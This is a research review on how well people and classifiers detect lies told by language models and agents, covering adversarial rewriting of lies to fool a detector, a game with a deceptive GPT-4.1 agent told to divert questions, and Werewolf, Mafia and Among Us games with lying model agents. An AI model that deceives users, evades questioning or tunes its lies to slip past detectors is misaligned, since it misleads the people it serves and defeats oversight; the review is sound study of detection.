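The first column of the table offers some support for the idea that fluent text makes readers less suspicious. People who judged truthfulness directly rated the rewritten invented stories as more truthful than the true stories, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect is weaker than it looks, because the three groups of readers saw the same true stories but gave them average ratings ranging from 5.88 to 6.38 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average for the invented stories rose only from 6.13 for the originals to 6.50 for the most highly rated rewrites. Much of the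 difference between conditions may therefore come from differences between the groups, or from how a true story compares with the other nine stories a reader has just seen.

The rewriting also left a large clue, story length, that people failed to use. GPT-4-turbo had instructions to keep each story at almost the same length, but when it rewrote without guidance, it cut the invented stories from an average of 275 words to 206, while the true stories averaged 311. If story lengths follow a normal curve, a reader who called every story under about 260 words invented would have been right roughly three-quarters of the time. Cognitive load theory predicts that lies are shorter, yet people rated these invented stories as more truthful than the true ones.

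No one warned the readers that a model had rewritten some of the text, and Kleinberg and colleagues think a warning might have weakened the effect. The results also come from models from before 2025, which made a single attempt at each story.

### When the judge is a classifier

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people and a model at the same rewriting task. The judge was a classifier, not a person. The researchers had trained it on Hippocorpus stories, and it sorted new ones correctly 78% of the time.

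The researchers recruited 330 people and gave each person one story to rewrite so that a lie would read as true or a truth would read as a lie. The rewriter had to preserve the meaning, keep the text natural and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, the rewriter saw the classifier's label and confidence, and could try again up to ten times. Meta's Llama 3.3 did the same task under the same rules. The researchers chose this 2024 model because it did better than two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.

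| Rewriting that changed the classifier's verdict | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies it then called true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths it then called lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The 90.6% figure depends on repeated attempts with feedback. On its first try, the model succeeded with 53.8% of the lies. The first-try figure may be closer to everyday use because a deceiver talking to a customer doesn't usually receive a score after every sentence, though the customer's replies provide some feedback.

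The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning truth or lies. This alone made the classifier accept 35.4% of the lies but reject only 0.8% of the truths. The researchers had picked only stories, both true and false, on which the classifier was correct and very confident, and extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average when anything changes. That drift should have affected both groups similarly, so something about the model's ordinary prose made the classifier more likely to accept a story as true.

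#### Why the model could not make a truth sound like a lie

The changes in wording help explain both results. Pfründer and colleagues gave each story a reality monitoring score, which rises when a text has more words about perception and fewer about thinking. People raised the score by 0.81 when disguising a lie and lowered it by 2.96 when making a truth sound false, the right direction each time according to the theory. Llama 3.3 raised it in both cases, by 2.26 and 2.57 respectively. It also made the text harder to read in both cases, by the equivalent of seven to nine years of schooling.

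The model therefore seems to have one way of writing, which resembles honest recollection, at least to this classifier. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training a model to be honest mostly rewards factual accuracy, so the model may not learn how a liar's account differs in style from an honest one. This is only a conjecture, and they attacked a single classifier, whose quirks may explain some of the results.

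The failure with truths is as informative about the fluency argument as the success with lies. The argument describes a model that gives every statement the same surface style, but such a model's lies and truths may still be distinguishable. After Llama 3.3 rewrote the texts, the classifier called 96% of the truths true and caught only 9% of the lies, but it still gave a randomly chosen truth a more honest score than a randomly chosen lie 77% of the time. For the texts that people had rewritten, this figure was 59%.

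Llama 3.3 fooled the classifier mainly by shifting all of the classifier's scores towards "true", which increased its truth bias. People lowered the classifier's accuracy on lies by less, but weakened its ability to tell lies from truths by more. A classifier with a much higher threshold for accepting a statement as true would catch many of the lies that Llama 3.3 had disguised.

#### The waffle breakfast

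One example in the paper goes against the overall result. The original is an invented story about taking a niece out for waffles, and the classifier was 84% confident that it was a lie. In one person's rewrite, the narrator picks up the niece "around 9 in the morning", they talk for about an hour, and then "we left, we were both full and in a good mood". This version has careless punctuation and run-on sentences, and the classifier was 78% confident that it was true.

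Llama 3.3's first attempt drops the time of day, keeps the restaurant's name and has the pair leave "with full bellies and big smiles". It ends by calling the outing a perfect day for making lasting memories. The classifier still rated it a lie, but only barely, at 50.4%.

The person's version is less fluent and more specific. It sounds like a memory of a real morning, while the model's sounds like a brochure. A single pair of texts can't outweigh the averages, but it shows that a more fluent text can be less credible. It is unknown whether human readers would agree with the classifier, because Pfründer and colleagues asked people only whether each rewritten story matched a summary of the original. They propose an experiment with human judges next.

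Human accuracy on this material had little room to fall. Kleinberg and colleagues drew on the same collection and found that people who judged truthfulness directly couldn't tell true stories from invented ones. The features that Llama 3.3 altered helped a classifier trained on thousands of labeled stories, but they were probably of little use to human readers.

### Lies that a model composes from scratch

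Both rewriting experiments gave the model a human story and measured what was left of the human cues. They didn't test the fluency view directly, because an agent that lies does not start from a person's draft. A direct test would have people and a model each write true and false statements about the same facts, then ask readers to judge them all. If the fluency view is right, readers should have a lower d-prime for the model's statements than for people's.

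Readers would also need to judge the machine's lies against its truths. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiments, every rewritten text was a lie and every true story was in a person's own words, so a reader could have caught every lie just by spotting machine prose. Recognising machine prose doesn't help in a conversation with an agent, because the agent writes both its lies and its truths.

Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis, of the Greek institute ICS-FORTH, compared chatbots' lies with their truths, though without human judges. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 and a chatbot based on Llama, both now old, to write honest and deceptive reviews of places to visit, in English as an American and in Spanish as a Mexican. In three of the four combinations of chatbot and language, the deceptive reviews contained significantly more adverbs, as human lies do in several cultures. In all four, honest reviews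 were more positive and deceptive ones more negative, whereas in the human research they used for comparison, emotional wording was a sign only of lies.

This counts against the claim that a model's lies and truths read alike. But the figures are rough, with only about 30 reviews for each chatbot and language. The chatbots were also told to write something deceptive, so they may have imitated the expected style of a fake review, which an agent lying to close a sale has good reason to avoid.

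Most research on fake reviews doesn't help with this question. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that detect lies from text, about two in five of which were about fake reviews. It included only reports on lies that people told, and treated false news, lies by language models and the detection of AI-written text as separate fields.

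### How much there was for fluency to remove

The fluency argument assumes that human lies carry useful cues. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) doubt this in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* They suspect that earlier lie-detection programs succeeded by relying on quirks in how researchers collected the texts.

To test the idea, researchers asked people in Germany and Britain to choose a factual claim they firmly believed, such as that camels store fat in their humps. Each person explained the belief, then wrote one argument for the claim and one for its opposite. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. This produced 484 honest and 484 dishonest arguments in German and 402 of each in English. An earlier German collection, in which people stated their belief only after writing, added 1,031 more arguments.

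The researchers measured length, complexity, vocabulary, pronouns, hedging, emotion and many other features. None had a statistically significant connection with lying in any of the three collections. Classifiers and language models did little better than chance at sorting the texts, and larger language models weren't noticeably better than smaller ones.

Velutharambath and colleagues found significant cues to lying in four older English collections, but the links were weak and inconsistent. A standard measure of how "authentic" a text sounds was associated with honesty in people's opinions about moral issues but with lying in accounts of their plans. Other research they describe found that liars say "I" less often in individualistic cultures but more often in collectivistic ones, and that honest people writing in a second language produce simple accounts that resemble lies.

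There is reason to expect few cues to lying in arguments about whether a camel's hump holds water or fat. The honest writers weren't remembering an experience, so reality monitoring gives no reason to expect more detail from them, and arguing for water may not take much more effort than arguing for fat. An agent is in a similar position when it tells a customer that a product is safe or a price is final. For claims like these, human lies may already have as few cues as machine lies would have under the fluency argument, in which case machine lies would be little harder to catch than human ones.

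#### A ceiling, but above chance

Loconte and colleagues are less pessimistic. They combined the results of 3,653 programs on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements are lies. Methods that rely on a single cue, such as the number of checkable details, reached only 55–60%. Trained people who score statements on many features reach about 70%. Newer and more complex programs have barely improved on older ones, and the researchers think accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%.

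They convert between accuracy and the standardised gap between lies and truths with a simple formula, where Φ is the reverse of the function z and half of the statements are lies:

accuracy = Φ(gap ÷ 2)

An average accuracy of 74.4% corresponds to a gap between lies and truths of about 1.3 standard deviations (d-prime), compared with about 0.2 for unaided people. If that average is right, written lies contain much more information than readers use, and fluent rewriting could remove it.

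The average probably overstates how well the programs detect lies, though. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. A quarter of the reports used collections in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could learn to recognise where a review came from instead of whether it was honest. Accuracy dropped by nearly 5 percentage points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset, and some programs did no better than chance on another kind of lie. When nine statements in ten were true, or nine in ten were false, average accuracy was 83.6%, less than the 90% that a program would score by always giving the more common verdict.

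Both papers can be right. Accounts of personal experience probably carry weak cues to lying, which programs trained on many similar texts can combine, while arguments about general facts may carry hardly any. Loconte and colleagues also note that nearly two-thirds of the reports were studies of complete fabrications, which are likely to differ most from truths.

Liars often change one detail in an otherwise true account. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested how well programs detect these embedded lies. The best program, a version of Llama trained for the purpose, was right 64% of the time. Another had scored 79% on complete fabrications in earlier research but scored 56% on embedded lies, recognising 76% of the true statements and 35% of the deceptive ones. An agent that answers nine questions honestly and lies about the tenth is telling an embedded lie, and would be hard to catch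 even if it wrote badly.

#### What fluency could cost different judges

People who judge a stranger's written statement without help are close to chance, so better-written lies can lower their accuracy by only a few percentage points before it reaches chance. It could fall below chance only if fluent lies seemed more honest than truths. That may happen when a machine's lies appear alongside truths written by people, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' experiments. It is much less likely when the machine wrote both, because the truths are then just as fluent.

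Trained coders and classifiers can lose more accuracy than ordinary readers because they start at 70% or more. Polished lies are therefore a greater concern for a company that screens insurance claims or job applications by their wording than for an ordinary reader. Pfründer and colleagues' classifier missed about a third of the lies it had confidently detected once they were paraphrased, even though the paraphrasing was not intended to deceive.

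Fluency may affect ordinary readers more before they start judging whether a text is honest. Pfründer and colleagues use Levine's truth-default theory to explain why disguising a lie is easier than making a truth look false. The disguise only has to remove whatever would prompt suspicion, such as a vague passage or a detail that doesn't fit. People who are chatting with an agent and haven't been asked to judge its honesty may never wonder whether a smooth answer is a lie. Rating tasks can't measure this effect because they ask people to judge.

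## The view that machine lies leave traces people could use

The fluency research uses finished texts, whose writers chose what to put in and what to leave out. An agent in conversation has less control because someone can ask it what it was doing at a certain time, and it then has to lie, tell the truth or avoid the question. People who hold the third view think this pressure makes a lying agent answer differently from an honest one, however fluent its sentences are. They think people miss the difference because they concentrate on what the agent claims and overlook how it answers.

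Training may make language models evasive. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that training on human ratings discourages outright falsehoods but permits or even rewards hedging and omission. A model with a reason to mislead may then change the subject more often than it lies. Every copy of the model has had the same training, so the habit should recur across conversations, and people could in principle learn to recognize it.

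### An interrogation game at a science festival

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Trieste, reports the most direct test, a game run for three days at an Italian-language science festival. Each visitor read a short case file and then questioned two agents about it, asking each up to four questions. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One had instructions always to tell the truth. The other had committed the offence in the case file, and its instructions allowed but did not require it to lie. Each agent had to persuade the visitor to keep it switched on, and neither could see the other's conversation. The visitor then shut one of them off, and the game revealed whether it was the deceptive one.

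Visitors chose correctly in 235 of the 415 sessions that reached a verdict, or 56.6%. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so they probably did slightly better than chance. The uncertainty may be a little larger than that, because people could play more than once and the game didn't record who was playing.

When a judge chooses between two speakers, the conversion to d-prime is

d-prime = √2 × z(accuracy) = 1.41 × 0.167 ≈ 0.24

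Bond and DePaulo's mean for human lies is also 0.24, but the interval for the visitors runs from about 0.07 to 0.41, which is too wide to establish that the two values are this close.

The two designs are also only roughly comparable. Bond and DePaulo's judges usually assessed a recording of less than a minute and could ask nothing, whereas visitors chose their own questions and read several replies. Visitors also knew that exactly one agent was deceptive. The formula accounts for this only by assuming that a visitor forms one overall impression of each agent and picks the one that seems more suspicious. The deceptive agent could answer some questions truthfully, so visitors had to identify an untrustworthy speaker rather than judge whether a particular statement was a lie.

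#### Results by case

Candussio and colleagues could identify the case in 322 of the sessions. The last row of the table follows by subtraction.

| Case | Sessions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive email sent from a festival's account | 147 | 59.9% |
| Theft of a university's bank passwords | 83 | 55.4% |
| Villain disguised as a superhero | 92 | 46.7% |
| Case not identified | 93 | 62.4% |

Candussio and colleagues suggest that the superhero case was hardest because the deceptive agent had to maintain a false identity as well as lie about the facts. That is plausible, but differences of this size among the three cases would arise by chance about one time in seven. Visitors were also most accurate in the sessions with no identified case, which makes the breakdown by case hard to trust.

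#### More questions and cleverer questions

Visitors who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost the same as the overall figure. Accuracy was highest among those who asked six, but there were only 36 such sessions. These figures don't show that extra questions are useless, because visitors decided when to stop. They may have stopped early when they caught an agent in an obvious evasion and kept going when they were baffled.

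Candussio and colleagues also read the transcripts and identified four strategies that visitors used. The most common, used in 65% of sessions, was to ask both agents nearly the same questions. The average overlap between the two sets of questions was 0.56 when the visitor chose correctly and 0.52 otherwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the other three strategies.

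| Strategy | Share of sessions | Correct when used | Correct when not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing an agent directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asking about a specific fact in the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asking what the other agent would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Direct accusation has the largest gap, nearly ten points. On these numbers, a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time if accusing made no difference, so it is suggestive at best. Candussio and colleagues think that people who accuse have often already made up their minds, and that the accusation gives the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. Visitors may also have resorted to accusations when they had no better idea. Either way, an accusation is a poor test because an innocent agent will deny it too.

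Factual questions failed because visitors had no knowledge from outside the message, which is more surprising since such knowledge helps people catch human lies. Both agents had the same case file, and visitors had no access log or witness to check an alibi against, so asking about timestamps only produced two plausible stories.

The question about what the other agent would say comes from a riddle in which one of two guards always lies and the other always tells the truth. The question works only if the liar has to lie every time, and the lying agent here did not have to.

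### What the deceptive agent did differently

The researchers then compared 2,269 replies from the two kinds of agent. They counted words, questions put back to the visitor, and hedges, which they defined as any of 19 Italian expressions such as *forse* ("perhaps").

| Average per reply | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions back to the visitor | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Hedges | 0.19 | 0.36 |
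| Replies with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |

These differences are larger than most of the cues to human lying, but each visitor saw only a small sample of the agents' writing. On average, a visitor read fewer than three replies from each agent. In those replies, the deceptive agent asked the visitor roughly one question and the truthful agent roughly a third of one. A visitor would be unlikely to notice that one agent's paragraphs were four words shorter.

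Hedging alone gives some information about whether a reply is deceptive. Someone who read a single reply and called it deceptive whenever it contained a hedge would be right 56.6% of the time, the same accuracy visitors reached after questioning both agents.

Candussio and colleagues combined the markers, along with the use of ellipses, in a logistic regression, which weighs several measurements to estimate the probability of an outcome. The model predicted which of the two agents was deceptive from each agent's averages on these markers and the differences between the agents. They fitted it on four-fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest, rotating until every session had been tested. It was right 75.6% of the time, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.0. Questions back to the visitor carried the most weight, followed by hedging.

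They also tried the rule "pick the agent that used fewer words", which was right 60.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the visitors could have done better. With 415 sessions, the rule's 95% interval runs from about 56% to 65%, which includes the visitors' score. The researchers also already had the game data when they chose "fewer words" over "more words".

#### Whether the comparison is fair

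The formula learned from about 330 games labeled with the right answer. Most visitors had presumably seen no such games beforehand, and nobody suggested that they look at style. The formula was also tested on the same three cases, model and instructions that it had learned from, and nobody has tried it on a different agent. The visitors also had to think of questions, while the formula only measured the replies they got.

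Still, it learned a simple rule, "Shut off the agent that keeps asking you questions," which anyone could follow after hearing it once. So the gap isn't like the one between a person and a program that tracks thousands of words.

The lens model, which Hartwig and Bond used for human lies, gives a rough idea of where accuracy was lost. For a choice between two equally likely answers, an accuracy of p corresponds to a correlation of 2p − 1 between verdicts and the truth, which is 0.13 for the visitors and 0.51 for the formula. If 0.51 represents how well the cues identified the deceptive agent, the visitors' correlation was about a quarter of what the cues allowed (0.13 ÷ 0.51). For Hartwig and Bond's judges, it was nearly three-fifths (0.21 ÷ 0.36). The figures come from different kinds of task, but the main limit with human lies was the weakness of the cues, while in RogueAI it seems to have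 been how judges used them.

That supports the hopeful view, but it doesn't show why visitors judged badly. Candussio and colleagues infer from the low accuracy and the strategies in the transcripts that visitors ignored the most useful signal. They don't report whether visitors tended to shut off the agent that hedged more or asked more questions, which would test the idea directly. Hartwig and Bond found that people usually do distrust speakers who sound uncertain, so visitors may have noticed the hedging but given more weight to something less useful, such as which agent seemed friendlier.

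### Liars in games played by models

Other researchers have looked for traces of lying in games where every player is a language model and some have a secret reason to mislead the rest. These games produce far more text than a festival does, but none of the studies below asked people to identify the liars.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks most closely at the wording, using 150 games of Werewolf that 12 models played in Chinese. In Werewolf, a few wolves, who know each other, play against a majority of villagers, who try to identify the wolves and vote them out. Some villagers have special powers, such as checking another player's identity at night, and these change what they talk about. The researchers therefore compared 1,394 remarks by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by villagers without powers, and adjusted for the model and the length of the remark.

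The differences were small. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, each by about 0.07 per 100 words. That is one extra word in roughly 1,400, and the platform cut every speech off at 240 characters. Wolves also hedged more, by about 0.06 per 100 words. The hedging gap in RogueAI was about 0.26, though the two studies used different lists of expressions in different languages.

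Emotional language separated the two groups best. A randomly chosen wolf remark scored higher on it than a randomly chosen villager remark about 57% of the time. But the difference disappeared when Cui and colleagues removed the word *tai* ("too") from their list. One wolf had called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which expresses suspicion more than emotion.

Human raters noticed differences between wolves and villagers that the word counts missed. Three Chinese speakers who knew the game rated 392 remarks on scales from 0 to 3, without knowing who had made them. They rated wolves higher than villagers on excessive self-justification (by 0.42), presenting themselves as trustworthy (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and emotional emphasis (0.19). This is modest evidence that people can see such traces if they know what to look for. The researchers chose most of these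 scales partly because language models had earlier rated wolves and villagers differently on them, so the results need repeating on new games.

Cui and colleagues also gave five language models one remark at a time and asked whether a wolf or a villager had made it. Each judging model had seen two labelled examples of wolf remarks and two of villager remarks, taken from other games played by the model that made the remark. The judges were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That implies a d-prime of at least 0.5 to 1.1, well above what people achieve when judging human lies.

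But these figures don't measure lie detection, because the researchers never checked whether any remark was false. Wolves can tell the truth, and villagers can make honest mistakes. Wolves also know who their partners are, which changes what they talk about whether or not they lie. A classifier separated the wolves' side from the villagers' side with 85.7% accuracy. It separated villagers with special powers from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, even though both are on the honest side, so it had probably learned mostly how different roles talk.

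*WOLF* (2025), another Werewolf test for language models, comes closer to labelling lies. It asks both the model that made each statement and the other players whether the statement is deceptive. This is more precise than labelling statements by the speaker's role, although a model's report on its own honesty is weak evidence.

#### A detector that did worse on machines

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared machine and human liars in Mafia, a game with much the same rules as Werewolf. It used 35 games played by GPT-4o agents and 28 that people had played online. GPT-4-turbo read the transcripts and named the two players it thought were the mafia. It got at least one right in 52% of attempts on the machine games and 59% on the human games, compared with 38% and 40% for random guessing.

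Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blend in better than people. The gap is small, though, and the attempts were not independent, because the detector, GPT-4-turbo, read the same games again after each day of play. The average machine game was also much longer, at about 29,500 words against about 430 for the average human game. If machine lies left many traces, 70 times as much text should have helped the detector, unless the volume of talk buried them. Either way, the result is a problem for the view that people could use such traces, because a person would have even more trouble with 29,500 words than GPT-4-turbo did.

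### Whether the traces belong to lying, to the prompt or to the model

The agents' instructions in RogueAI may explain its markers. In the email case, the deceptive agent was told to "divert without giving a direct answer" if a visitor asked how it had sent the message. In the bank case, it was told to divert the conversation "without directly lying" if asked about the time of the theft. An agent following these instructions would naturally answer with questions. The truthful agent was told to explain anything it left out, which would make its replies longer.

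So the formula may have detected obedience to the word "divert". Much of what it picked up may not have been lying, because a question that changes the subject is not a false statement. An innocent agent with an embarrassing secret might change the subject too. The truthful agent in the bank case had been shut down by a fault and preferred not to mention it, but Candussio and colleagues pooled the replies from all the cases, so the effect of that secret cannot be seen.

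To test the influence of the prompt more directly, Cui and colleagues took 200 points in their Werewolf games where a villager was about to speak and had six models write the next speech. They told the models either that the speaker was a villager or that the speaker was a wolf who should talk like a villager, and kept the public conversation up to that point identical. The wolf prompt alone raised the use of words expressing certainty by 0.16 per 100 words, more than twice the gap between wolves and villagers in the real games. The change in wording therefore doesn't depend on having lied earlier in the game or on having partners to protect.

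#### Evasion without an order to evade

Language-model agents are sometimes evasive without being told to be. Milkowski and Weninger had agents running on Llama 3.2, a small Meta model from 2024, play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few impostors secretly kill members of a spaceship's crew and the players meet to discuss whom to eject. The agents were given roles, rules and goals, but no instructions on how to deceive. A Gemini model sorted the deceptive remarks by type, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 50. It classed 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and only 2.2% as false statements. Equivocation increased with the number of players ejected, which suggests that the agents became vaguer as suspicion grew.

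That looks like the hedging in RogueAI, but it wouldn't help a listener much. In the published breakdown by role, equivocation is the most common type for crew members too, although they had no killings to hide. There is also no category for honest remarks that happen to be vague. The impostors differed from the crew in asserting or denying facts ("I saw Red in Storage") slightly more often, in 1.7% of their remarks compared with 0.5% of the crew's. Nearly all other remarks were suggestions about what to do next.

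Vagueness also turns up in false text outside games. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compares neutral and deliberately false passages by the same model on the same topic, using two open models. The false passages often referred to "many residents", "local officials" or "recent months" where a true account could have named people and dates. They also used shorter words in nearly every comparison. The vagueness fits the verifiability approach and goes against the expectation that models lie with specific made-up details, as they do when they invent court cases. But the researchers had asked for misinformation, and text written to that request may differ from what a model writes when it lies for a purpose.

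#### Signals that track the instruction

Research on automated detectors supports the suspicion about prompts. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors that rely on a model's word probabilities or on its internal activity, which no user can see. The detectors' balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 when the researchers prompted models to lie, but only between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on models they had trained to deny a hidden trait. A detector that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the trait.

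von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how a detector can latch on to the wrong thing. They gave models problems such as 7 + 6 with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. Several detectors followed the instruction and not the arithmetic, treating the answer that complied as the true one. Others responded to how likely the model was to produce the answer. All eight of the earlier detectors that von Klinski and colleagues examined failed at least one of their tests.

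The failures of these detectors show that a signal found in prompted lies can be absent from lies that arise in other ways. They don't prove that visible markers would fail in the same way, because the detectors read a model's internal state.

#### One model's habits

People's chances of learning a machine's habits depend on how widely models share them. In Cui and colleagues' data, a word-based classifier fitted to remarks by one model's wolves and villagers was right only 52.7% of the time on the other models. It was right 95.9% of the time on the model it was fitted to, but that figure is inflated because the researchers tested it on the same remarks they used to fit it.

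A marker can also reverse direction from one setting to another. The deceptive agent in RogueAI wrote slightly less than the truthful one, whereas human raters thought the wolves in Werewolf explained themselves too much. Both could be responses to the situation, since an agent ordered to avoid a question has little to add, while a player facing a vote has to defend itself. A rule that worked in one setting could then mislead people in the other.

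### Whether people could learn the cues

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people learn the markers of a lying agent and are then tested on whether they catch more of its lies. Candussio and colleagues mention that one possible reason for the visitors' poor results is that they weren't told to pay attention to style, but they didn't run a version of the game with that instruction. The game could serve as a training tool, since it reveals the roles at the end and lets players reread the transcript, but measuring improvement would require following the same players across sessions.

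The closest evidence on whether practice helps is *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), in which middle-school pupils played a group game over two days and cast 215 votes on which player was an AI. The odds of a correct vote were about one and a half times as high on the second day, and pupils needed fewer rounds to find the AI. They seem to have remembered what had worked, including questions about the AI's body and surroundings. But they were learning to tell a machine from a person, which doesn't help people detect lies from an agent they already know is a machine.

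Another approach is to point out manipulation as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that flags individual messages from a manipulative agent and explains the tactic and hidden incentive behind them. Its experiment compares people who see the flags with people who don't, measuring their responses and how far their beliefs shift. This tests how much the interface helps people more than what they could learn to notice on their own.

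In research on human lies, training people in cues has helped only slightly, but people did much better when they judged by detail alone in the research that Kleinberg and colleagues followed up. One good cue may be easier to use than a list. In RogueAI, a natural cue to try would be which agent answers with questions, and the game's designers could test it by telling half of the visitors to look for it.

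Any such rule could easily fail once deceivers knew about it. When Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o that readers would look for detail, its rewritten lies became as detailed as truths. RogueAI's agent might need only one more sentence in its instructions, telling it to answer directly and never ask a question back. But that could also help expose the deceiver, because an agent that can't dodge a question has to give a false answer that someone may be able to check.

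Unlike the festival visitors, users also have no honest agent to compare with the deceptive one. The formula that scored 75.6% could compare the two agents' replies. Someone talking to a single assistant would need to know how often it hedges when it is honest, since a good assistant also hedges when it is unsure and asks questions to find out what the user needs. Suppose that one reply in ten is deceptive and that hedges are as common as they were in RogueAI. A reply with a hedge would then have a 17% chance of being deceptive, so a user who distrusted every hedged reply would be wrong about most of them.

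## Whether people expect machines to tell the truth

One explanation for why people miss machines' lies is that they don't think of machines as things that lie, so they rarely consider the possibility. An evasive answer gives a liar away only to someone who has considered that the speaker might be lying.

People might expect a machine to tell the truth for three different reasons. They may think it can't lie because it has no intentions, they may accept that it could lie but see no motive because a computer has nothing to gain, or they may think that computers get things right. Someone who thinks a chatbot can't lie may still expect mistakes and check its answers, whereas someone who thinks it is accurate has little reason to check. In Levine's truth-default theory, learning that a speaker has something to gain can make a listener suspicious, so people who think machines have no motive to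 lie would lack that reason for suspicion.

### Whether a machine can lie

People readily say that a machine lied when they know what it was trying to do. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 people in the United States a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. In some versions Ken was an experienced employee, and in others he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. Kneer also varied whether the manager was in her office or had gone out without Ken noticing, in which case his statement was true by accident.

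| Readers who said that Ken | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| lied, when the statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| lied, when the statement happened to be true | 75% | 64% |
| meant to deceive, when the statement was false | 83% | 85% |
| meant to deceive, when the statement happened to be true | 97% | 78% |

The figures for intention come from Kneer's published regression. When the statement was false, readers judged the human and the robot almost identically and blamed them equally. When it happened to be true, readers were clearly less willing to say the robot had meant to deceive than to say the human had. The difference in how many said each had lied, 75% against 64%, could be due to chance.

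Hidalgo (2021), in *Trusting machines versus humans*, argues that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, an accidentally true statement should have reduced blame more for the robot than for the human, but it reduced both by about the same amount. The lower figure for the robot's intention is consistent with Hidalgo's argument, however, since readers seem to have needed some harm before they were as sure about the robot's motives as about the human's.

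*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a study led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, also found that people readily call a machine deceptive. Each of its 498 participants read one story in which a robot lied about something other than itself, hid an ability, or pretended to have an ability it lacked. Participants recognised all three as deceptive, but 58% thought the first could be justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024). They rated hiding an ability as the most deceptive and approved of it least, as Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports.

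In these stories, the experimenter told readers what the robot thought, what it said and what was true, so nobody had to do the hard part of detection, which is noticing that something is wrong. The answers show that people have no objection in principle to the idea of a lying machine, but not that the idea occurs to them while they are talking to one.

#### How users explain false answers

For *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive answers, and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. Nine of the 12 said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive intentionally, because it isn't conscious. One of them, an engineer at a robotics company, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

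Only half of the interviewees offered an explanation for the false answers. Some thought the system produces answers that sound coherent whether or not they are right. Others thought it had misread their wording or learned from faulty data. In the survey, half of the respondents held ChatGPT's designers responsible, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users.

The interviewees were probably right to call most of what they had seen "incompetence." The survey counted a wide range of answers as deceptive, including oversimplified and outdated ones, which are usually errors. In the version that Zhan and colleagues published in 2025, oversimplified answers were the most common type, reported by 54% of respondents, followed by outdated information at 47%. Only 16% had come across fabricated stories.

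Users who attribute a machine's false statements to incompetence would be poorly prepared for an agent that lies. They will expect mistakes on difficult questions, but an agent with a sales target would lie where it helps meet that target, for example in a simple statement that the refund period has ended. A user might look up an obscure date and accept the refund claim without checking it.

The survey can't show how common this attitude is, because Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who thought they had caught ChatGPT out.

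### Whether a machine has a reason to lie

S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), he and Jinyoung Kim asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket online through a human or machine chat agent. The agent then asked for their credit card details, and participants reported how willing they were to share them. Their ratings of five statements about interacting with machines measured how strongly they held the heuristic.

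People who strongly believed that machines are more trustworthy than humans were more willing to give their card details to a machine agent than to a human one, while the type of agent made no difference to other people. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* suggests that this trust may come from a belief that machines don't gossip or intend to use people's data illegally. Sundar, one of the researchers, warns that the people who build and run a machine may intend to do so even if the machine doesn't.

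That warning applies more strongly to an agent that talks. A customer may be right that a language model doesn't want her money, but the shop that wrote its instructions does. The experiment did not test this case, because it measured people's willingness to hand over information, not whether they believed what the agent told them.

#### Expecting a cooperative opponent

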